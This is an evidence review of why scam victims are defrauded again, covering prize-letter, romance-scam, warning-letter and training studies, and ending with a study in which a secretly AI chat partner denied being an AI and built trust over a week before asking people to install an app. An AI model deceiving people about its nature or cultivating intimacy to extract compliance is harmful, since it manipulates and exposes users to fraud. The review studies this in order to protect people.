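Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, showed the same scam letter to 701 American adults, some of whom had been defrauded before. The letter said that they had won $500,000 and should call an "activation number" to claim it. Participants rated how likely they were to call. Half were asked to sum up the letter in their own words, and the other half to study its details. The researchers had hoped that summing it up would make people warier, but the two groups were about equally willing to call.

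People who had received a similar offer before were less willing to call than people who never had. Among those who had received one, the 50 who had responded were more willing to call than those who had not. Having been a victim of financial fraud in general made no reliable difference.

People who respond to a prize letter are probably more attracted to prize letters than others are, and could remain so after learning a good deal. As the invented example shows, past responders may therefore have learned from experience, despite the "apparent failure to learn from experience" that Nolte and colleagues see in them. The lower willingness of people who had received similar offers may be because seeing scams without losing money teaches people to ignore them, or because people who already distrust such letters are better at remembering them as a type.

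The experiment measured intentions rather than actual calls, and its participants were 38 years old on average, much younger than most victims of mail fraud. The link between past responding and willingness to call became weak when the researchers took other characteristics into account, and it was statistically reliable only after they removed four measures that overlapped with others. However, past responders were more willing to call even though everyone received exactly one letter, so extra mail can't explain the difference.

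In the scammers' records, 62% of people paid again and 9% paid more than 20 times, so any protection they gained from being deceived was often too weak to prevent another payment. People may still learn from the experience, since these victims might have paid even more often without it. But for someone deciding whether a past victim needs help, the risk of paying again matters more than whether the experience reduced it.

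Better scam recognition alone might not change this much. In Nolte and colleagues' experiment, 75% of participants judged the letter to be a scam, yet 43% were willing to consider calling, so at least 18% were willing to consider it even though they thought the letter was a scam.

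## Romance-scam victims and the limits of recognising a scam

In a romance scam, a criminal builds a fake relationship online, often over months of daily conversation, and then asks the victim for money. A scammer who offers love is probably harder to refuse than one who offers a prize. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) report in *Love as Bait* that 264 Dutch victims lost an average of almost €29,000 each in 2023. If a painful loss were enough to teach people to resist deception, romance-scam victims should be among the hardest people to fool again.

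### What a victim could learn at each stage

Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan combined 50 earlier studies into a crime script, a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out a crime. Scammers often skip steps or go back to earlier ones, so the script describes what they may do rather than a fixed sequence. Most of the evidence came from victims, investigators and case files, and very little from scammers. Nobody has yet tested the script against new cases.

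Scammers start by creating a profile with a job and a life story that will later explain why they need money. They usually steal the photographs from models, strangers or earlier victims. A victim could learn to search online for a suitor's photograph, but the search only helps if the picture already appears elsewhere, and scammers increasingly use AI-generated images.

After making contact on a dating site or social network, scammers almost always move the conversation to a private channel such as WhatsApp, where the site can't monitor it. A past victim would recognise this step. But honest daters exchange phone numbers too, so anyone who treats this move as proof of fraud will turn away many genuine people.

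The grooming that follows builds trust and attachment. Scammers write at regular times, send gifts, declare their love early and adapt their life story to whatever the victim reveals. A past victim might notice how fast things are moving, or that the new partner shares every one of their interests. These signs are also weak, because a real relationship that is going well can feel much the same. Knowing about the scam doesn't remove its appeal. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, a study of professionals who help scam victims with brain injuries, a therapist admitted, "I get sort of bit sucked in too".

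Many scammers also isolate their victims, for example by asking them to keep the relationship secret from friends and family. This is a better warning sign, and the victim can respond by telling a friend, who isn't in love and so may see the problem sooner.

The first request for money is often small, perhaps for a phone or part of a plane ticket. It shows the scammer whether the victim will pay and makes later requests harder to refuse. For a past victim, a request for money should be the clearest sign of a scam, because they can notice it without judging whether the partner is sincere.

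Larger requests usually come with an emergency, such as a car accident on the way to the airport, and with supporting characters such as a doctor, lawyer or customs official. If the victim objects, the scammer may return to grooming, go silent or threaten to end the relationship. A past victim could learn that paying for one emergency leads to another. But people can miss even strong signs while they are attached to the scammer. Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims for *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*. Some had travelled to Ghana to sign for money they expected to receive, and men with guns held them in an isolated room for a couple of days. They flew home still believing the story, and kept paying until the police told them it was a scam.

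When a victim stops paying, some scammers threaten to publish intimate pictures. Recognising the scam is little help by then, because the scammer has real pictures to publish.

Other scammers get back in touch and confess that the relationship began as a fraud, but say that they then fell in love for real. Before long they ask for money again. As with a recovery scam, knowing about the first fraud gives the victim no reason to refuse. The victim would need the more general lesson that a declaration of love followed by a request for money is suspicious, whoever makes it.

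### Traits that outlast the fraud

Buchanan and Whitty (2013), in *The online dating romance scam*, tested whether loneliness, sensation seeking, romantic beliefs and three personality traits predicted who had been fooled by a scammer, with or without losing money. They surveyed 853 members of a dating company's sites and 397 users of a support site for romance-scam victims.

Only romantic beliefs did, in both samples. Idealisation was the important part. The researchers measured it with three statements, such as that a relationship with one's "true love" will be nearly perfect.

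| Group | Idealisation | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Dating-site members, not fooled | 9.96 | 46.29 |
| Dating-site members, fooled | 11.81 | 48.13 |
| Support-site users, not fooled | 8.05 | 44.18 |
| Support-site users, fooled but lost no money | 10.52 | 44.75 |
| Support-site users, lost money | 11.46 | 48.68 |

Each extra point on the idealisation scale was associated with 11% higher odds of being fooled among dating-site members and 25% higher odds among support-site users. Buchanan and Whitty consider this a very small effect, equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.12, but that figure is for a single point, and people's scores typically differ by about four. Based on the averages in the table, victims and non-victims among dating-site members differ by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. The groups still overlap far too much for a dating site to identify future victims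 by their romantic beliefs.

Victims' tendency to idealise romantic partners probably persists after a first fraud. Victims surveyed after a scam still idealised partners more than other people did. Buchanan and Whitty also found that victims who had lost more money or suffered more distress had neither stronger nor weaker romantic beliefs, which suggests that the scam hadn't changed those beliefs. The evidence is indirect because nobody measured the beliefs beforehand. But a person can easily learn how scams work and still expect a perfect partner, because they can conclude that the last one wasn't the right person.

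*Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2016), a larger British survey, compared 200 romance-scam victims with more than 10,000 people who had never been victims of a mass-marketing scam. Victims tended to be middle-aged and well educated. They scored higher on urgency (a tendency to act rashly when feelings run high), sensation seeking and addictive disposition. How much people thought they knew about cybersecurity made no reliable difference.

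Together, these characteristics explained about 35% of the variation in who was scammed, by one common measure, but some of them may only predict who dates online. Whitty compared victims with the general public, which includes many people who never use dating sites and so rarely meet this kind of scammer. When Buchanan and Whitty compared victims with other online daters, sensation seeking did not predict who was scammed.

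If such traits also made people fall for scams again, repeat victims should have more of them than people defrauded once. Whitty tested this in *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood* (2019), using victims of all kinds of online fraud from the same survey. Of the 1,057 victims, 329 (about 31%) had been defrauded more than once. (The article gives 45%, apparently by dividing 329 by the 728 one-off victims.) The two groups did not differ reliably in age, education or any of the personality traits. Impulsive people may therefore be more likely to become victims, but no more likely than other victims to be defrauded again. However, some one-off victims will be defrauded again later, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

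### Spotting a fake profile

Recognising a scam matters most before an attachment forms, when a person is only looking at a profile. In *Who can spot an online romance scam?* (2019), Whitty showed 261 British adults ten genuine dating profiles and ten fake ones. On average, they judged 6.7 of the fake profiles and 6.8 of the genuine ones correctly. This was better than guessing, which would average five of each, but they still missed about a third of the fake profiles. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, was about 0.9, and they had almost no bias towards calling profiles fake or genuine.

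The 28% of participants who believed they had spotted a dating scam before correctly judged about 0.7 more of the 20 profiles than similar participants who didn't. Half the profiles were genuine, so being more suspicious of every profile would have gained them little, and the result suggests they were slightly better at telling real profiles from fake ones. Experience may not be the cause, since people who are good at spotting fakes will have spotted more of them. These participants also believed they had seen through a scam, which is a different experience from falling for one.

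Spending longer on the profiles was linked to accuracy about twice as strongly as having spotted a scam before (standardised coefficients of 0.235 and 0.124). This is encouraging because people can slow down even if they have never met a scammer.

The fake profiles came from a public list of scammers whom moderators had already caught, so the most convincing fakes were probably missing. In one profile, a scammer using the name Richkid01 claimed to be a single father who was "out here in seach of my lost ribs". People who spot fake profiles like this may have learned to notice bad writing, which a language model can easily fix.

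### The need for companionship

Better recognition would help little if victims had strong reasons to take the risk anyway. The FINRA Foundation's *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021) examined what drives people into one scam after another. The foundation, which teaches Americans about investing, commissioned the study with AARP, an organisation for people over 50. Consultants reviewed the literature, interviewed five specialists in fraud and addiction, held two workshops with experts and conducted eight interviews with repeat victims or victims' relatives and friends.

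The report concludes that romance-scam victims were "likely" looking for companionship, and that feeling rejected or unattached made this need stronger. It quotes only two such victims. Kevin's wife had left him for another man, and he said he had lost his daughter as well. Joyce owned a shop and a building with three flats, but had no children and was terrified of growing old alone. The researchers had hypothesized before the interviews that circumstances like these cause repeat victimization. They could hardly have found out if this was wrong, because they did so few interviews and none with people who had been defrauded only once.

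The idea is still plausible, and it explains how someone could fully understand one scam and fall for the next. After Joyce learns that her suitor was a criminal, she is still afraid of growing old alone. She has also lost what felt like a real relationship, which some victims find worse than losing the money. The FINRA Foundation suggests that this leaves repeat victims with a greater need than before, which makes them more vulnerable.

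A lonely person also has more to lose by being wrongly suspicious. If they wrongly suspect a suitor, they may lose the partner they were hoping for, whereas wrongly suspecting a message from their bank only means making a phone call. They may therefore want much stronger evidence before deciding that a suitor is fake, even if they can read the signs as well as anyone.

Whitty's interviews included a man who had fallen for the same scam more than 40 times, each time with new criminals. He was almost certainly familiar with how it worked. Whitty compares such victims to gamblers who keep playing because they feel they almost won. On this account, a victim who came close to having a loving partner may see the failure as a reason to try again. This explanation fits the man's case, but the interviews can't show how many repeat victims think this way.

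Buchanan and Whitty found that loneliness did not predict who was fooled. Most people on a dating site want a companion, so this need can't easily explain why some of them fall for a scammer and others don't, but it may explain why victims go back to the places where scammers look for them. In the support-site sample, people who had lost money were lonelier on average than those who had been fooled without losing any. This difference was not reliable once the researchers took romantic beliefs and personality into account, and the loss may itself have made people lonelier.

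Attachment may also stop people from using judgment they use elsewhere. *Online romance scams and victimhood* (2019) argues that victims sometimes break the normal rules for weighing evidence, but in ways peculiar to romantic attachment. A woman who checks every investment carefully may still accept a weak excuse from a man she loves. If this is right, a lesson she learned calmly after one scam ended may not come to mind during the next.

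### Victims who stop

In Buchanan and Whitty's survey of dating-site members, most of those who had believed in a fake partner lost no money (110, compared with 20 who lost some). Some of the 110 may have left before the scammer asked for money, while others may have refused to pay.

On the support site, 216 people had lost money and 114 had been fooled without losing any. About 65% of the fooled people there had therefore lost money, compared with about 15% in the other sample. The two groups also differed in age and country, but people who have lost a lot of money are probably much more likely to look for a support site. Researchers who recruit there will meet few people who noticed the fraud early and moved on.

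In *I knew it was a scam*, Cross (2023) analysed 1,015 reports of romance fraud to Scamwatch, an Australian reporting service, and identified five kinds of trigger that made people realise they were being deceived: further requests for money, the way the other person communicated, checks on their story, something the offender did, and being told by a third party. So people notice some of the signs in the crime script, and some check. But the reports came from people who had already realised, and they don't show whether those people recognised the next scammer any sooner.

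There is also some evidence that victims change their habits. The Japanese fraud victims surveyed by Ueno and colleagues said they had become slower to answer the phone. In Whitty's comparison of one-off and repeat victims, the only reliable difference was that repeat victims more often read consumer advice such as fraud alerts. Each step up on a five-point scale of how often they read it was associated with 23% higher odds of being a repeat victim. Whitty takes this as a sign that the advice works badly and may even expose people to scammers.

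Another possible explanation is that repeat victims started reading advice because of an earlier fraud. One-off victims described their habits in the six months before their only fraud, while repeat victims described theirs in the six months before their latest one, when many had already been defrauded. If so, they had learned to look for help, but it wasn't enough to protect them the next time.

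People who learned more successfully from a first scam are much harder to find. A survey counts someone who is defrauded once and then turns down ten scammers as a one-off victim, the same as someone no scammer approached again. The ten refusals involve no payments and probably lead to few police reports, and a study of chronic victims excludes this person. The evidence on romance scams therefore shows that knowing the scheme doesn't always protect people, but it can't show how often it does. To find out, researchers would have to follow people after a first scam and record both the approaches they refuse and those they fall for.

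### What victims can use against an AI partner

The most useful lesson a romance-scam victim can apply to AI manipulation is to distrust money requests from someone they have never met. The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre's *Romance fraud* advises never sending money to someone you do not know personally. This rule works just as well if the partner is an AI system that writes beautifully and never contradicts itself. It also doesn't require the victim to reject someone who may be genuine, since they can refuse to pay and carry on talking.

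But victims may not realise that the rule applies to romance-baiting, in which the scammer builds a relationship and then persuades the victim to make a fake investment, sometimes through an app that the criminals built. The victim may think the money is going into their own account, not to the partner. Past victims therefore need to apply the rule to any investment that an online partner recommends.

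Victims may also come away believing that a fake partner eventually gives himself away. After a scam ends, the misspelled messages, the stolen photograph and the excuses for avoiding video calls can all seem obvious, and a victim may expect the same signs next time. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that some scammers now use chatbots and deepfake video calls, although there is still little research on how common this is. A victim whose last fake partner always claimed his camera was broken may take a clear video call from the next one as proof that he is real.

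## Warnings and training against scams

When victims draw the wrong lesson from a scam, a short conversation with someone who knows how scams work might correct it. In a 2014 field experiment, Scheibe and colleagues tried something similar with Americans who had already fallen for telemarketing scams. It is one of the closest tests of what past victims can still learn.

### A phone call to past victims

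The Stanford Center on Longevity, whose staff took part in the research, summarises the experiment in *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. Elderly volunteers at an AARP call centre phoned the participants to talk about fraud. The volunteers warned some people about the scam they would later face and others about a different one. A control group got no warning.

Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned participants with a mock scam. The assistant said that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that the caller's company would charge $279 to help them apply. A real criminal would have asked for a bank account number immediately, but the assistant only asked them to accept a package with information and an invoice. Otherwise, the call was very realistic. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) report in *Effective forewarning requires central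 route processing* that the assistant had worked as a professional telemarketer and that the researchers selected participants without their consent. Because participants didn't know they were in a study, the study itself gave them no reason to be on guard.

The researchers sorted the answers into outright acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal and outright refusal. Both warnings made outright acceptance less common than in the control group. But people warned about the same scam more often refused outright, whereas people warned about a different scam more often accepted sceptically.

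The warning about a different scam therefore transferred, though it seems to have raised doubt more than it raised refusals. A sceptic who accepts the package is still one step closer to paying, but may only want to read the paperwork before deciding. Nobody had to pay anything, so the experiment can't show which sceptics would have lost money.

### Why the less relevant warning lasted longer

The warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four. The warning about a different scam still worked after four.

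One explanation is that people remember the two warnings differently. Someone warned about fake government grants can remember the warning as a fact about grants, which works very well until they forget the details. Someone warned about a different scam can't recognise the grant offer from its details, so any protection must come from a more general idea, such as that a stranger who phones and asks for a fee may be a criminal. That general idea may be easier to remember.

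This explanation has two problems. The people warned about grants had also talked with a volunteer about fraud, so they should have kept the general idea too. Contrary to this explanation, short lessons on a single technique also seem to last longer than broad ones in prebunking research. The pattern may partly be chance, because splitting the participants by both warning and delay leaves fewer people in each comparison. It would be unwise to design warnings around this pattern until someone has repeated the experiment.

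Even if the pattern is real, it is near transfer, because both warnings prepared people for a phone call from a stranger and the test was such a call. A similar warning might help against an AI system that makes the same call in a cloned voice. The experiment gives much less reason to expect it to help against a chatbot that has befriended someone over a month.

The mock caller made no genuine offers either, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people had become better at spotting scams or just less friendly to callers. Being less friendly may be enough to protect this group. Scammers trade the names of people who have paid before, so an unexpected call to one of them about a fee is probably more likely to be a scam than the same call to most people.

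The control group also consisted of past victims, so the experiment tests what a warning adds to the experience of being scammed. It found that a conversation could still add something. Because the experiment included only victims, it doesn't show whether they learn more or less from a warning than other people do. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, suggest that victims may be particularly receptive.

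### Warning letters and real payments

Langton and colleagues tested whether mailed warnings reduced real payments to scammers, and split the results by how often people had paid before. They randomly divided 2,253 addresses of known mail-fraud victims into three groups. One group got a letter from the Postal Inspection Service saying that they had sent money to an address under investigation and that criminals had probably added them to a shared list. The back of the letter showed how to recognise scam mail. Another group got the same letter, followed over the next few weeks by a series of brochures, a newspaper and a thank-you card. None of the materials called anyone a "victim", because earlier research suggested that the word could threaten people's self-image and make the message backfire.

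The table shows the share of addresses from which someone sent money to a scammer again within four months.

| Known history of payments | No warning | One letter | Several mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent payment (274 addresses) | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Several recent payments (297) | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| Also in scammers' records from 1999 to 2018 (1,682) | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
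| All addresses | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |

The largest drop was among people whose payments went back years, although Langton and colleagues had expected the warnings to work best for people who had paid only once. The first row compares eight addresses with six, too few to show that one-time victims learn less. But the drop among long-term victims does show that they could still learn after years of paying scammers.

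The steadiest payers may be an exception. In the group with the longest history, several mailings lowered the share who paid exactly once during the four months from 17.7% to 11.7%, but the share who paid at least twice was 13.9% with or without the mailings. This comparison is only suggestive, because the number of payments did not differ reliably between people who were sent the mailings and people who were not. If the pattern is real, the warnings stopped some occasional payments but did little for the people losing the most.

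The overall benefit of several mailings is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller benefit of a single letter could be. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a 22.4% relative reduction from several mailings, but the counts in the final report give 17.9%. Some mailings arrived after the researchers had started counting payments, so part of the benefit may have come from fresh reminders, as Lain and colleagues suspected of practice phishing. The benefit might therefore have shrunk once the mailings stopped.

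Few people seem to have remembered the letter for long. In a survey that began almost four months after it went out, only about a third of the respondents who had been sent it recalled it. (The report's text says about 60%, but according to its table that is the share who did not.)

### Warnings that don't come to mind

A warning doesn't help if people don't think of it when the scammer calls. Daiku and colleagues cite a survey by Japan's National Police Agency in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method the criminals used. Yet 67.4% of victims said they hadn't considered that it might be a scam.

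These figures show that many people can know about a scam and still not recognise it while it is happening to them. They don't prove that warnings fail, because the survey results don't include a comparison with people who escaped the scam. If 90% of those people knew the method, knowing it probably helped.

Daiku and colleagues tested a possible reason in an online experiment with 162 people in Japan. They hid a warning in what looked like a practice questionnaire about psychology. The warning claimed that white letters on a black background make readers gullible and that con artists exploit this "black background effect", which the researchers had made up. The control group read about a real phenomenon instead.

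Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water for 60 seconds. Half were told to read it carefully, and the other half had to do arithmetic at the same time, such as deciding whether 56 − 17 is larger than 8 × 5. The table shows how manipulative participants thought the advertiser was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Read carefully | Read while doing sums |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 5.01 | 4.47 |
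| Not warned | 4.20 | 4.35 |

The warning raised suspicion by 0.81 points among careful readers and by 0.12 points among distracted readers, but this difference could be due to chance. Careful readers were also less interested in buying the water if they had been warned.

The distracted participants still remembered the warning. Of the 79 people who got it, 76 later recognised the name of the effect in a list. How suspicious people had been was not reliably linked to how well they could recall the warning when asked, but it was linked to whether they said they had thought of the questionnaire while reading the advertisement. A quiz after a fraud course is therefore a poor guide to whether the lesson will come to mind during a fraud.

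The evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference between careful and distracted readers accounted for only about 2% of the variation in suspicion, and a very small pilot study did not find this difference. Participants also self-reported whether they had thought of the questionnaire, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

The participants who read most carefully became suspicious because of white letters on a black background, which are not a sign of a scam. Careful attention helps people apply the rules they have learned, including bad ones such as "scammers can't spell".

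### Emotion and the wish to say yes

Scammers are more likely to frighten people or tell them they have won something than to distract them with sums. Daiku and colleagues argue that strong emotion also keeps people from thinking carefully and so from remembering warnings, but they did not test this.

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of emotion, but without warnings, in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*. They had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a secretly rigged reaction game for money. To excite people in one group, they made them lose a large sum and then slowly win money to the sound of clapping or a cash register. To upset people in another, they made them win a large sum and then slowly lose money to boos and buzzers. A third group won or lost little and heard nothing. Between rounds, everyone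 rated advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, had identified as misleading.

Excited players and upset players reported a stronger intention to buy the products than calm players did, but they did not find the advertisements more believable. The effects were similar in both age groups.

So emotion may make people want to accept an offer without making them believe in it. This fits the prize-letter experiment by Nolte and colleagues, in which some people would consider calling even though they suspected a scam. If so, a warning that only teaches people to recognise a false offer would not help those who are tempted by an offer they already suspect is false.

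An important weakness of the result is that the main analysis covers only the players whose emotions changed as intended, a little over half of those in the exciting and upsetting games. The researchers assigned the games at random, but excluding the other players could have made the groups differ in other ways. People who get worked up easily over a game may also be keener shoppers, which could explain some of the difference.

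One experiment studied distraction and the other gave no warning, so neither shows that emotion makes people forget a warning. The idea is still plausible, and it suggests a precaution that Kircanski and colleagues recommend, which is to put off financial decisions until one feels calm. People can follow this advice without knowing whether an offer is a scam or whether the caller is an AI system. But they have to remember it while they are upset, so it may help to agree in advance to talk to a particular friend before sending money.

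### Practising as the target

A game can let people encounter scams often enough to learn the tactics without losing money. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute mobile game with 3,000 people in India. Unlike Bad News, where players act as the deceiver, ShieldUp! makes them the target. They make choices in stories based on real scams, then read an explanation of the tactics involved, such as false claims of authority, fake popularity, urgency and small requests that gradually grow.

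Roy and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups. One played ShieldUp!, another watched scam-awareness videos and read safety tips, and the third played an unrelated game about a running dinosaur. Everyone took a test before and after with five scams and five genuine situations that they could click through on a screen. The ShieldUp! and awareness groups took it again 21 days later.

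People who had played ShieldUp! improved more at recognising scams than either of the other groups. Compared with the dinosaur game, ShieldUp! had a moderate effect, and the videos and tips had a smaller one. Both kinds of training also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts. After 21 days, the ShieldUp! players were still better at recognising scams, while the extra distrust of genuine offers had faded in both groups.

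At first the players flagged more scams but also more genuine offers, because they had become both better at telling the two apart and more suspicious overall. Three weeks later, mostly the better discernment remained, as it should after a good lesson. The extra suspicion may have faded because people meet real discounts every week and learn again that most of them are honest. The email lessons that Alberts and colleagues tested, by contrast, only made people more suspicious.

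The ShieldUp! and awareness groups may also have begun to trust the genuine offers again because they had become familiar with the test. Roy and colleagues changed the appearance of the ten items between tests but kept the same storylines, so by day 21 participants were judging them for the third time. The dinosaur group did not take the last test, so it is unclear how much people improve through repetition alone. Repetition can't easily explain why ShieldUp! players stayed ahead of the awareness group, which took the same tests.

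The designers also based the game and the test on the same 31 accounts by scam victims, so the test measured near transfer, meaning how well the training carried over to scams much like those in the game. Roy and colleagues, who work at Google as researchers, built the game as well as testing it, so an independent trial with different scams would be useful.

Recognising a scam on a test is also easier than refusing one in real life. The participants knew that some of the ten situations were scams, and they did not have to deal with a scammer's replies. They also rated how likely they were to continue with each situation, which is closer to measuring refusal, but the main results cover only whether they labelled each situation correctly. Roy and colleagues did not report separate results for people who had lost money to a scam, but they suggest that future training should take previous experience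 of scams into account.

### A lesson about investments and its reminder

Burke and colleagues followed people for six months, much longer than Roy and colleagues did. Their panel was designed to represent American adults and included people who had no internet access until the organisers provided it. A total of 1,976 people completed the first part in May 2019. A third of them watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, a third read the same information as text, and the rest got no lesson.

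The lesson covered five techniques:

- promises of enormous returns
- false claims of expertise
- the claim that many similar people have already invested
- pressure to act quickly
- small gifts that make people feel they owe something in return

Participants then judged three investment offers. Two came from real fraudulent pitches that used several of these techniques, and one came word for word from a large brokerage firm. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest, from 1 to 10. They also distributed 20 balls, each representing a 5% chance, among five possible outcomes, from losing most or all of their money to making a lot. The researchers could then see whether people expected a loss or just weren't interested in investing.

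| Immediately after the lesson | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest, fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Willingness to invest, genuine offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Expected chance of losing money, fraudulent offers | 28.8% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Expected chance of losing money, genuine offer | 32.4% | 36.4% | 35.5% |

People who received no lesson found the frauds slightly more attractive than the genuine investment and expected them to be slightly safer. The lessons reversed this. The text lesson also lowered interest in the genuine investment, but only about a quarter as much as it lowered interest in the frauds. For the video lesson, the proportion was about a sixth. So people became a little more cautious in general and much better at telling the offers apart.

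This is one of the clearest gains in discernment from any short lesson on fraud, but the test was fairly easy. The fraudulent offers used techniques that people had read about minutes earlier, and there was only one genuine offer. A careful brokerage firm's pitch also reads quite differently from a swindler's promise of enormous returns. An AI-written scam that copied the firm's style would be a harder test.

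Six months later, people who had received only one lesson were no better at spotting the frauds than the control group, who had received none. Half of those who had a lesson also got a reminder after three months, and this group was still less willing to invest in the frauds and more likely to expect a loss. They were about as interested in the genuine offers as the control group. They also scored higher on a short test of knowledge about investment fraud, so they seem to have remembered the content as well as the need for caution.

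The "reminder" repeated the whole lesson in the other format, so people who had watched the video now read the text, and vice versa. The second lesson may have strengthened the memory of the first, or people may have remembered a lesson from three months ago better than one from six months ago. It is hard to tell which, because Burke and colleagues did not test anyone at three months or give any group its only lesson then. The distinction may not matter much to an organisation that can repeat a three-minute video.

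People with higher cognitive ability and more financial knowledge gained more from the lessons, especially from the text and the reminder. Six months later, among people with less of either, those who had read only the text thought the frauds were less likely to lose money than those who had no lesson did. They may have remembered seeing the offers but forgotten why the offers were suspicious. The video on its own did not have this effect.

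Burke and colleagues compared people by cognitive ability and financial knowledge because earlier research had linked both to fraud. They did not report a comparison by past victimization, so a lesson that works on average could work better or worse for people who have already lost money.

### Warnings at the moment of payment

A bank or shop can keep customers from forgetting a warning by giving it just before they pay. But by then customers may already trust the scammer more than the warning. *Mental States*, a 2022 study based on interviews with scam victims, found that about 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform. About 35% had skipped the warnings, and 12% had asked the scammer why a warning had appeared. Some thought it was a general notice not meant for them, or a fault in the platform.

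All these percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so there were probably only 17 victims. The study also can't show how often such warnings work, because it didn't include people who saw one and cancelled the payment. It does show that victims may understand a warning but not act on it because they don't think they are in a scam, so the warning seems irrelevant.

Scammers can also prepare their victims to dismiss warnings. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), which the FTC published, describes people who bought gift cards for scammers. They had seen the shop's warning signs, but the scammers had coached them to ignore these, in effect inoculating them against honest advice. A criminal using a chatbot could do the same to many victims at once and answer each person's doubts as they came up.

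A committee of officials, researchers and companies wrote the review, which doesn't necessarily reflect the views of its members' organisations. It identifies four obstacles to warning people about scams: people think scams happen to others, scammers stir up emotions that disrupt reasoning, people forget what they have learned, and warnings at the moment of payment often fail. The committee found little research that tested scam warnings directly, so it also relied on studies of health campaigns and other public messages.

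The evidence that people forget warnings is fairly consistent. In one small study, people who had received a leaflet about fake technical support were no better at resisting a staged scam two weeks later than people who hadn't. The evidence that strong emotion disrupts the memory of warnings is weaker than the review suggests. The review cites an experiment by Daiku and colleagues, but the participants were doing arithmetic, which doesn't directly test the effect of strong emotion.

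The Advisory Group also cites several studies in which living through a negative event reduced optimism bias in some situations. This gives some support to the idea that past scam victims are more realistic about their own risk. But these studies are about negative events in general, and the Japanese fraud victims surveyed by Ueno and colleagues were still more confident than non-victims.

The Advisory Group recommends warnings that are memorable, call for a few simple steps and come with reminders. It also suggests telling people what is true, such as that the government will never ask for gift cards, because older adults who repeatedly hear a false claim may later remember it as true. Warnings can cover particular scams or general tactics. Scheibe and colleagues' results support using both, since one kind produced more outright refusals and the other seemed to last longer.

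The review also describes a 2003 AARP study that compared ways of preparing people for telemarketing fraud. Asking people to imagine the caller as a man in a black ski mask at their door did not protect them against a later test call, but having them make their own plan for getting off the phone made them less responsive. Someone who has decided to say "I never buy anything over the phone" and hang up can do so however convincing the caller is, and without knowing whether the caller is human.

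## A week-long test of AI and human partners

A prepared line for ending a phone call is little use against a texting partner who is pleasant for a week before asking for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how people treat such a partner when it is secretly an AI. They had 22 volunteers text a human and an AI system for seven days, without telling them that either was an AI.

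### Seven days of texting

The volunteers came mainly from a university community, and most had a degree. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' manuals. They offered steady attention and emotional support but no romance. The AI partner denied being an AI if asked.

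On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The request simulated the step in romance-baiting when victims install a fake investment platform. Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner, learned that one of the two was an AI, and had to say which.

The questionnaires also covered age, education, general trust in other people, use of AI products and how often participants talked to people they had never met. They did not ask whether anyone had been scammed before, so the experiment can't show whether past victims trusted the AI less. It was also too small to test this. If a quarter of the participants had been victims, there would have been only five or six of them to compare with the rest.

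### How strong the evidence is

Participants trusted the AI more than the human. The table covers four sets of three statements, each rated from 1 to 5, and their average. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. The effect size is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person.

| What participants rated | p-value | Effect size in favour of the AI |
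|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliability | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Trust in the online conversation | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall | 0.007 | 0.64 |

Gressel and colleagues label the effect sizes r, and an r of 0.64 would be very large. But the effect sizes match the p-values only if they are a form of Cohen's d, and a d of 0.64 is moderate. If the differences between each participant's trust in the AI and in the human were normally distributed, about three quarters of participants would have trusted the AI more.

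The AI's largest lead was in emotional trust, which includes being able to confide in the partner. Its lead in reliability, which includes keeping promises, could be due to chance. Someone who hands over their savings is relying on a promise, so reliability may matter more for fraud than a warm conversation.

The request to install an app gives weaker evidence. About 10 of the 22 participants (46%) installed an app when the AI asked, and about 4 (18%) did when the human asked. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test of it. Because every participant received both requests, its significance depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one or more of them did not, p is between 0.07 and 0.18, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

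Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported to accountants that bots were 2.5 times more effective. That ratio comes from a difference of about six people. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, and no scammers took part. A practised scammer might have done better, although scammers who handle dozens of conversations at once can give little attention to each.

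The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, so trying it was also a favour to a friend. Some participants may have found a productivity app more useful. The study could have removed this problem by having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants.

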